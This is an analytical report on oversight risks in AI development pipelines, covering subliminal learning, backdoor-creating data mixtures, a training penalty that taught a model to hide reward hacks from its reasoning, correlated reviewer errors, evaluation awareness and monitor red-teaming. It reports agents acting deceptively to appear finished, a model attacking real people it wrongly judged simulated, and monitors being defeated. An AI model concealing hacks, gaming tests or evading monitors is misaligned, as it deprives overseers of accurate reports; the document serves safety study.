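Cloud says in IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that subliminal learning occurs only if teacher and student come from the same base model, so developers need to worry about it in a limited number of settings. A company that builds several versions on one pretrained model is in one of those settings whenever one version writes data for the next. If it pretrains E from scratch, A's lists of numbers should be harmless in this respect.

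Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In experiments by Nief and colleagues, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but only when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) as the training. With a different system prompt or none, the same student mentioned wolves in 13 to 20% of its answers. The effect also depended on LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was of medium complexity, and it disappeared when all the weights were trained. A company that trains all the weights may therefore face little risk from subliminal learning. This is hard to confirm for OpenAI's models, in which Cloud's team found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't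 disclose how its fine-tuning service trains them.

The effect may not need a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed models' favourite animals by training them on random numbers with certain numbers excluded. The best numbers to exclude varied between models, and even between runs of the same recipe. The result is preliminary, and an ordinary filter is unlikely to make such a selection by accident. But it means B can influence E purely through what it removes.

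The best evidence from a company's own pipeline concerns Google's Gemini. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers, but before reinforcement learning. It had three traits that other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written the answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Presumably the rest of the data also carried the traits, and the new teacher's answers taught Gemini to behave differently.

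Models at a company have inherited unwanted traits from a teacher model, and filtering did not reliably remove them. It isn't clear that this was subliminal learning, which Engels and Nanda list as one of seven possible explanations. A simpler one is that the filter missed some answers that showed the trait only mildly.

### Ordinary data with side effects

Training data can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the data's subject, no matter who wrote the data. In earlier experiments, training on insecure computer code made models give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, and training on outdated bird names made them respond as if it were the 19th century. Researchers knew of only a few dozen such datasets, most of which they had built by hand or found by accident.

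In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), mostly at the nonprofit Transluce, automated the search for small datasets that would make a model show a certain behaviour more often, but that read like ordinary training data and give a human reader no reason to expect the effect. The search yielded 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. It used a model of only 1.7 billion weights, but many of the datasets also worked on larger models and on models from other families.

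They then tested whether machine learning researchers could predict the side effects of 64 datasets by reading them. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have given 50%. A frontier model was right 86% of the time, although larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones. A reviewer at a company would probably do worse than the researchers, since nobody would give them possible side effects to choose from. But Ye and colleagues searched for surprising datasets, so their collection provides almost no evidence of how common side effects are in normal training data.

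At least one side effect has reached a released model. Ye and colleagues write that a dataset for teaching business skills to Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after deployment. Anthropic left that part of the training out of Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the test report that Anthropic published with the model, honesty improved across the board, but the model did somewhat worse on prompt injection and in adversarial situations. The likely reason is that the omitted training had also covered these.

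A check of general ability might not reveal such a change. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat trained GPT-4.1 on left- or right-leaning questions and answers about economics. The data was factually defensible and passed moderation. The model's views shifted the same way on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste, while its general capabilities stayed the same. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned.

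### Parts that are harmless alone

In the examples so far, the problem has been in a single dataset, so a company could in principle find it by training a small model on that dataset and testing the result. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which this test would fail. They found that data with little or no effect of its own can create a backdoor once clean data is added. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt has a certain feature.

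In their simplest example, which is harmless, a teacher told to answer in German wrote lists of numbers, always for a user with the same name. A model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added a much larger number of ordinary lists for other users. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name, and never otherwise. Training for just as long on the original lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the reason.

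Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In simplified form, let *t* be how strongly the model connects German with the task of continuing lists, and *n* how strongly it connects German with the name. Every list in the original data involves both, so the data only tells the model that

t + n = 1

Training tends to settle on a large *t* and a small *n*. The test questions are ordinary conversation, with no lists to continue, so the model answers them in English. The clean lists involve the same task without the name and without any trace of German, which adds a second equation:

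t = 0, and therefore n = 1

Now the name alone makes the model answer in German. The clean data contains nothing bad, but it shows the model which feature to respond to.

The same pattern appeared with harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the mixture raised the rate of misaligned answers to one kind of prompt from about 7% to 16% but left the rate for ordinary prompts unchanged. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect without subliminal learning, both with bird names from a 19th-century book and in a small image classifier in which they trained all the weights.

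In a pipeline, one reviewer could test model A's practice problems, another could test a dataset from a different team, and both could correctly report finding nothing wrong. To catch the backdoor, someone would have to train a model on the mixture and test it with the feature that triggers the backdoor in the prompt. This remains a laboratory finding, from small language models and datasets that the researchers constructed for the purpose.

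A looser version of the problem reached the public in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model far too flattering and agreeable. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and had passed OpenAI's checks before release. OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. OpenAI was cautious about the cause, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it comes from a very widely used product.

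### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, partly to check for shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Its example is a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well.

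The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. Anyone monitoring the reasoning for such terms would have seen a large improvement. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

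A rough calculation shows how misleading the 61% is. Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there would be 126 at the end, of which it mentioned about 80. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only a tenth. The two results are compatible because a model can mention a hack in fewer or less obvious words.

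Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning. This supports Google's explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The comparison covers only two runs, but the explanation is plausible because the model could avoid the penalty more easily by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning than by giving up the shortcut.

Each decision behind such a mistake can be sensible. A penalty for shortcuts is a good idea, and a grader that sees the full record of the model's work can usually judge it better. The harm comes from combining the two, which a reviewer could easily overlook in a configuration file. The harm is the same whether a person or an agent sets up the reward. This has happened at Google, although the company describes the run as small and "not part of any production model".

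### Twenty small losses

Approved changes can also do harm when each has exactly the effect its reviewer expected. Suppose a model scores 90 out of 100 on a safety test. The company accepts a change to the training if it lowers the score by no more than 0.5 points from the previous version, since useful improvements often bring small losses. Over several months it makes 20 changes, each of which lowers the score by 0.4 points. Every change meets the rule, but together they reduce the score to 82.

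| Changes made | Safety score | Loss from the previous version | Loss from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | – | – |
| 1 | 89.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 87.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 86.0 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 82.0 | 0.4 | 8.0 |

All 20 changes pass, and the model loses 8 points. If it failed 10% of the tests before, it now fails 18%. Everyone followed the rule, but nobody approved a loss of 8 points. The rule allows a loss of up to 0.5 points per change, so *n* changes can lose up to 0.5 × *n* points, with no limit on the total.

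The remedy is a fixed baseline. The company keeps the original model's score and also requires that no later version fall more than, say, 2 points below it. The fifth change just passes, and the sixth fails. The team can then drop the sixth change, win back some of the earlier losses, or seek approval for a lower score from someone with the authority to grant it. This may seem unfair to whoever proposed the sixth change, since it is no worse than the first five, but the rule at least forces somebody to decide whether the total loss is acceptable.

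A baseline that moves with every release brings the problem back on a larger scale, because four releases that each lose 2 points also add up to a loss of 8. At least one baseline should therefore stay fixed for several generations. Each safety score also needs its own limit, because an average could hide a loss of honesty behind a large gain in jailbreak resistance.

In practice, measurement error makes the step-by-step rule even weaker. Suppose that the test consists of 1,000 independent prompts and the model passes about 90% of them. The standard error of the difference between two versions is then

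√(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 points, more than three times the loss that the company is trying to measure. A change that really costs 0.4 points would fail the test about 47% of the time, and a change that costs nothing would fail about 36% of the time. The test can barely tell them apart, and a team that simply repeats a failed test will soon get a pass. The total loss of 8 points, by contrast, is about five times the standard error and hard to miss. Using the same prompts for both versions usually reduces the error, but a comparison with the original still has a much larger effect to detect.

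The model each change is tested against also matters. If the company tests each change on top of the previous ones, the losses add up exactly, because each version's starting score is the last version's final score. If 20 teams test their changes separately against the original model, each can truthfully report a loss of 0.4 points, but the combined loss may be 3 points or 15. The changes might overlap, or might interact as Clarke and colleagues' datasets did. The company has to test the combined model to find out.

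This example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no public record of a company's safety score slipping like this over a long series of approved changes. Outsiders would rarely see it, since companies mostly publish scores for the models they release, not the versions in between. There is better evidence that tolerances can fail. In Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers, the check on general abilities let through drops far larger than 0.4 points.

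### Would testing the finished model be enough?

A company might decide to skip most of these checks and put its effort into testing the finished model. There are good reasons to do this. Users only encounter the finished model, and it contains every interaction between the parts, including those that no reviewer thought of. A good final test with a fixed baseline would catch the loss of 8 points even if no one had looked at the 20 changes. It could also catch an inherited trait even if no one understood how the trait got there.

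A final test finds only the problems it covers. GPT-4o's sycophancy and Opus 4.7's dishonesty both became known after release, although both companies test their models beforehand. A backdoor is even harder to find. The German-speaking model would pass any test that did not contain the name, and testers who don't know a backdoor exists have no reason to try that particular name. Models may also behave differently when they notice they are being tested.

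Training can make the final test unreliable, as in Google's run. An evaluator who looked for mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning would have rated the model safer at the end of the run than at the start. To discover the mistake, the evaluator would have needed to examine the solutions or know that the penalty had reached the reasoning. The evaluator could have seen from the training configuration, before the run began, that the penalty would do so.

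Companies put new models to work before release, so E may already have written training data for its successor by the time its final evaluation begins. If E fails, the company can cancel the release, but it must also find and replace everything E produced. By then it may be under pressure to ship, and a late failure reveals little about what to fix. In the example of the 20 changes, no single change is responsible for the failure, since reversing any one of them would recover only 0.4 points.

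The earlier checks still cannot replace the final one. Reviewers who read the data do little better than chance at predicting surprising side effects, and the datasets in Clarke and colleagues' experiments look harmless because they are harmless on their own. Better tools may help. The frontier model's 86% in Transluce's test is encouraging. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents a method for predicting, before training, which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken, though the claim that these predictions are accurate comes from the company itself.

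The earlier checks are probably most useful where separate pieces of work come together. A company could train a small model on the full data mixture before the main run, although a small model will not always react the way a large one does. It could have someone confirm exactly which text each reward applies to. It could also test a new model against an old, fixed baseline before letting it write any training data, while any bad trait is still confined to that model.

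## Can AI systems check one another's work?

AI companies already leave much of the checking to AI systems. In the pipeline from A to E, B filters the practice problems and D scores the finished model, so both are checkers. A real company may have several checkers at each step. They add more protection if they notice different faults than if they all miss the same ones.

### What the checkers do

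The most familiar job is code review, in which a model checks each proposed change to the company's software for bugs before anyone merges it. Other models grade experiments, as D does, or make estimates that people would find too tedious. For Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), language models estimated how long an engineer without AI would have needed for each change that 41 core contributors merged into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier.

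AI monitors read an agent's transcript, the record of its commands, their results and often its written reasoning. They can raise an alarm or stop the agent. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models.

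AI systems also check work when they summarise results for people. A researcher with fifty experiments running may read only a one-page summary, so the model that writes it determines which odd results she hears about.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both helped debug the infrastructure for their own evaluations.

### The case for AI checks

People could not read everything the agents produce. At OpenAI, agents were already running for about three times as many hours as the research staff worked. An AI monitor can read every transcript at any hour, and Chan and colleagues suggest that such tools could be more effective than human oversight, or cheaper. They also note that continuous monitoring of human researchers would be impractical and socially unacceptable, whereas companies can record everything an agent does. The record of an agent's work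 includes every command and usually its reasoning, which is more than the few notes and some code that a person leaves after a week on an experiment.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that monitors do better in practical settings when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts from companies, governments, non-profits and universities. It concludes that existing oversight techniques largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last.

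An AI reviewer that catches most faults is well worth having if nobody would otherwise check the work. It is harder to tell how much a company gains from adding a second and third reviewer.

### Three reviewers that miss the same faults

Suppose that three AI reviewers read model A's practice problems, and each misses 10% of the faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is

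0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%, so one fault in a thousand gets through.

Now suppose that 30% of each reviewer's misses are faults that all three miss, perhaps because the reviewers learned from similar data. These shared misses make up 0.3 × 10% = 3% of all faults. The other misses are still independent and add only about 0.04%. Roughly 30 faults in a thousand now get through, although each reviewer still misses only 10%. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once because they share a weakness.

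In general, if each of *n* reviewers misses a share *p* of the faults, and a share *β* of those misses is common to all of them, then

share missed by all ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as the company adds reviewers, but the first does not change at all.

| Reviewers | No shared misses | 10% shared | 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
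| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

With 30% of misses shared, the fourth and fifth reviewers catch almost no additional faults. A much weaker reviewer would help more if its misses were independent of the other three reviewers' misses. Even if it missed 30% of the faults, it would cut the share that gets through from 3% to about 0.9%.

### How alike the mistakes are

The 30% is only an assumption, but researchers have measured how similar models' mistakes are on exam-style questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared published answers from two leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33% and 13%.

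It would be a mistake to put the 60% into the formula above, because it does not measure how often two models fail on the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that is closer to what the formula needs. In simplified form, it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of zero means that two models agree no more often than their accuracy would predict. By chance, two of the reviewers above would both catch 81% of the faults and both miss 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they shared 30% of their misses, they would agree on about 87%, and κ would be 0.05/0.18, or about 0.28. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

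Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with similarly accurate models from other developers and found that the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Part of it might be an artefact, since good models will agree on an "error" whenever the answer key is wrong. Both studies also used models that are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing a training configuration. Still, the trend is discouraging, because companies will want to use their most capable models as reviewers.

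### Judges that favour their own kind

AI judges also tend to overrate models that make mistakes similar to their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other and deserve high scores, but a weaker correlation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

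Kim and colleagues describe a simple way this can happen. Suppose D grades another model's 1,000 answers by comparing them with its own. The model gets 300 wrong. D also gets 150 of those questions wrong, and on 60% of the 150 it gives the same wrong answer, so it passes 90 wrong answers. It also rejects, say, 30 right answers to questions it cannot answer. The model's score is then 700 − 30 + 90 = 760, or 76% instead of 70%.

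The effect reverses when the graded model is better than the judge, because the judge cannot give credit for correct answers it could not produce itself. This matters in a pipeline, where an older model often grades a newer and stronger one. The problem should be smaller if D has the correct answers or can run the code, as it often can when the task is to fix a bug. It will be largest for work with no answer key, such as choosing between two research plans.

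Epoch AI tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it sets for people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. One organisation's tasks are a small sample, but the result is worrying for any pipeline in which a model decides whether its own dataset or a colleague's goes into training.

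### What outsiders found inside the companies

METR has had the closest outside look at how companies monitor their agents. Its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, agents working on hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the quality of the monitors varied.

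A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, testing its monitors by acting in place of an AI model. The researcher defeated them with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the human counterpart of a model's written reasoning. METR therefore concluded that defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

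That conclusion depends on models needing to write out their reasoning for hard tasks, and METR found that the most advanced models did. By December this was less certain. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes AISI's test of how well models solve maths problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before.

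The two findings are compatible, because METR studied the models of early 2026. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on these tests, that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. A company that relies on monitors should repeat METR's kind of test with each new model, because earlier results may not apply to it.

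### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. This does not show that the model behaved any differently as a result.

In an audit of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored each transcript. The judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), who quotes the 43% figure from Anthropic's test report in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A choice influenced by awareness could be harmless,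 for example if the model merely remarks that the scenario looks artificial.

A model can also be wrong to suspect that its situation is simulated. During AISI's cyber evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows it thought nothing was real.

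Adding evaluators does not help with this problem. If model E behaves better whenever it recognises a test, everyone who uses that test gets the same false impression, including a human evaluator or a model from another company. The checks can fail together even if the checkers have nothing in common, because they rely on the same flawed evidence. Google's misplaced penalty had a similar effect, since it would have misled any monitor that looked for open mentions of hacking.

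### Planting faults to see what the checkers catch

The most direct way to measure a set of checks is to give it faults on purpose. Chan and colleagues call their version oversight red-teaming. In a controlled copy of the research environment, a company instructs an AI system to subvert the work, for instance by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating an evaluation result. It then counts how often its oversight systems notice:

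detection rate = planted faults caught / planted faults

Chan and colleagues recommend reporting the rate both overall and by type of task, since a good average could hide poor performance on some types. METR has red-teamed the internal agent monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The same exercise can show how much the reviewers' misses overlap if the company records each reviewer's result for each fault. If all three reviewers miss the same 3% of faults, the chance that 100 planted faults produce no joint miss is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result from even this small a test would therefore be fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 3%. A company that claims a rate below 0.1% should have tested about 3,000 planted faults without a single joint miss.

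Chan and colleagues note that the experiment does not show how often an AI system would attempt subversion without the instruction, and that the model may behave differently in a sandbox because it is less realistic than the company's real systems. Detection rates also depend on which faults the testers plant, so a rate means little without a description of them. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that in an AISI study the same monitor missed less than 1% of sabotage attempts in standard tests but 23% in harder ones.

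A monitor's detection rate also leaves out false alarms. Suppose 10 in 100,000 transcripts contain a serious fault, and a monitor catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the others. It will raise about 1,000 alarms, of which nine or ten are real. Staff who have to read about a hundred false reports for each true one may soon stop reading carefully, but the monitor's detection rate would still be 95%.

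How much of the agents' work a monitor sees also matters. A monitor that catches 95% of the faults in the work it sees, but sees only half of the work, catches less than half of all faults if they are equally common in both halves. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about monitoring, beginning with the claim that monitors cover every internal use of agents. Apollo Research, Hobbhahn's organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

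### Making the checks less alike

The evidence suggests that using a reviewer from another developer helps, but not very much. On the smaller of Kim and colleagues' leaderboards, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after accounting for accuracy. On the larger one, the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added nearly 8 more. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A different developer is therefore weak evidence of different blind spots, and a company would do better to plant faults in the work and measure how often both systems miss the same ones.

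Using an outside model is also difficult in practice, because it would have to read some of the company's most secret research, and few companies would send that to a competitor. A company could avoid sending its research out by running an open model on its own computers. That model might be less accurate, but as the arithmetic above shows, a weaker reviewer can still be worth adding if its mistakes are different enough.

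Varying the kind of check may help more. A program that runs the code against a set of tests doesn't share a language model's misunderstandings, though it will miss errors the tests don't cover. Network logs can show that an agent contacted an outside server even if every transcript reader accepted its explanation. AISI describes AI monitors as working alongside traditional security and network monitoring, which seems better than adding a fourth language model.

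Tests with known answers are useful for any checker. Kim and colleagues advise calibrating each pair of judge and judged model on questions with verified answers, because the bias varies from pair to pair. AISI tested a monitor that searches transcripts for cheating on examples that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. It treats its published counts as lower bounds. Such a test cannot measure how well the monitor catches cheating that people would also overlook. A company also needs to renew the examples, since old ones may end up in the next reviewer's training data.

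The last remedy is for people to check a random sample of the work, including work that the AI reviewers approved. Checking only flagged work would reveal the reviewers' false alarms but not the faults they missed. If a person reads 300 randomly chosen approved practice problems and finds no faults, the fault rate among approved problems is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce a sample with no faults less than 5% of the time. A set of 30,000 approved problems could still contain nearly 300 faulty ones.

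Human grading can pick up differences that automatic scores miss. In Epoch AI's November tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower when staff graded the work by hand. Those graders were judging the kind of work they do themselves, but sampling training data for surprising side effects is much harder, as Transluce's experiment showed.

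## Is human understanding keeping up with the output?

Random checks by people help only if the checkers can recognise a fault. Nobody has published a direct measurement of how well researchers at AI companies understand what their agents produce. The indirect evidence comes from experiments on learning, remarks by staff and the review records of open-source projects, and most of it suggests that understanding is falling behind.

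### Skills that fade when a machine does the work

The problem is much older than AI research. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft in which a computer runs the process while a person watches, ready to take over. That person has to be more skilled than average, because she takes over only when something has gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. But skills fade without use, and people learn to handle unusual situations mainly by running the process and seeing what happens. The people who monitored early automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge warned that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

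Even a highly motivated operator can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making her keep a log doesn't help much, because people can copy figures without taking them in. A more basic problem is that she has to judge whether the computer is doing the job well, when the plant's owner installed it because it does the job better than she does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

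She suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If they had to check the computer's decisions in detail, it would have to make them in a way and at a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. For an AI company, that would mean slowing its agents down.

The comparison with AI research is imperfect. A researcher who finds a fault in a dataset rarely has to react within seconds, and she can ask an agent to explain the code. But a chemical plant works in much the same way from year to year, while an AI company's software changes constantly, so its staff have to keep learning just to maintain their understanding of it.

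*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. It describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude takes the same coding skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken. One interviewee said that tracking down a difficult bug by hand involves reading a lot of irrelevant code, which teaches you how the whole system works, and that this learning doesn't happen when Claude goes straight to the bug. Others were less worried. One said the lost skills could come back if needed, and another doubted that coding would ever return to the old way. A few sometimes worked without Claude to stay sharp.

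The answers were not anonymous, and the models of that time are now well out of date. More recent remarks are more worrying. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic quotes an employee on the days when everything breaks: "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These are individual impressions, and nobody knows how typical they are.

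### A trial with 52 developers

The best experimental evidence concerns people who are learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used the programming language Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant and half to work without one. After a warm-up, everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio. The assistant, a chatbot based on GPT-4o, could see the participant's code and write a complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. It covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors, but not writing code.

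The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, gives the averages as 50% and 67%. (These figures don't quite match, since 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total than to 17%.) The AI group was about two minutes faster, but this could easily have been chance. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, which is probably the skill that matters most for checking an agent's work. The AI group likely did worse on these because they had less practice, as their median participant ran into only one error during the tasks, compared with three for the group without AI.

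Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
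| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People in the last row let the AI do the work and still understood it, and they took less than five minutes longer than those who handed everything over. That is encouraging for oversight, but the result comes from only two people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

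The trial has other limits. It lasted about an hour, the quiz came immediately afterwards, and participants had no reason to learn Trio for their own jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chatbot, because agents require even less input from the user. This seems plausible, but they did not test it, and they did not test Bainbridge's main claim that people lose skills they already have. Their result applies most directly to newcomers and to people working with unfamiliar software, which could soon include nearly everyone at a company where agents write new software every day.

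*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews similar experiments, which repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate performance while their later performance without it stays the same or falls. Results depend heavily on how people interact with the AI. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because nobody collects the data that would show it.

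### Four measures of human oversight

An AI company could collect such data about its own staff. Chan and colleagues propose several measures, four of which most directly concern the human side of oversight.

| Measure | What the company records | What it could show | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | The share of working time that people spend reviewing AI output, from software that classifies what is on their screens | How much oversight people actually carry out | Building the software and dealing with staff's privacy concerns |
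| High-stakes decisions | A short survey at each major decision, such as launching a training run, on what AI contributed and who checked it | Whether AI has a growing part in the decisions where mistakes matter most | Agreeing on which decisions count, and protecting answers that reveal strategy |
| Defects by level of review | Faults in a random sample of AI output, with their severity, the time until discovery and the kind of review | Whether more faults are getting past the checks | Labelling AI output and following it until faults appear |
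| Subversion incidents | Real cases in which an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment, manipulate a result or hide misbehaviour | Whether the work needs more oversight than before | Monitoring the agents and investigating each case |

Chan and colleagues consider the first two the easiest to start with and the defect rates the hardest. The defect rates are also the most informative, because they come closest to measuring the oversight gap. Suppose a company randomly samples 1,000 AI-written changes each quarter, all given the same kind of review, and the number that turn out to have serious faults after release rises from 10 to 20. Since the kind of review hasn't changed, the agents' work must now need more checking.

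Comparing different levels of review is harder. Suppose the company finds faults in 4% of thoroughly reviewed changes but only 2% of lightly reviewed ones. Engineers probably reserve thorough review for the most difficult changes, which are more likely to have faults, and a careful reviewer also finds faults that a hasty one would miss. To learn what review achieves, the company could randomly assign the level of review for some low-risk work.

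The other measures are ambiguous too. Researchers might spend less time on review because they have better tools or because they have given up. A rise in subversion incidents could mean that agents behave worse or that monitors have improved, and a count of zero could mean that the monitors detect nothing. To protect their reputations, researchers who answer the survey may understate AI's part in a decision. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If AI takes a larger part in major decisions while faults become more common, there is good reason to worry.

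Bodkin and colleagues object that no such measure, even if accurate, can show a company when automation has gone too far. If researchers' time on review falls from 20% to 15% and then to 10%, the data don't show where to stop. That depends on how much risk people will accept in return for faster progress, which no measurement can settle. A company could pick a limit, as governments do with speed limits, but it would have to defend the number. Faults and incidents also come to light late, perhaps after a new model has trained on the faulty data.

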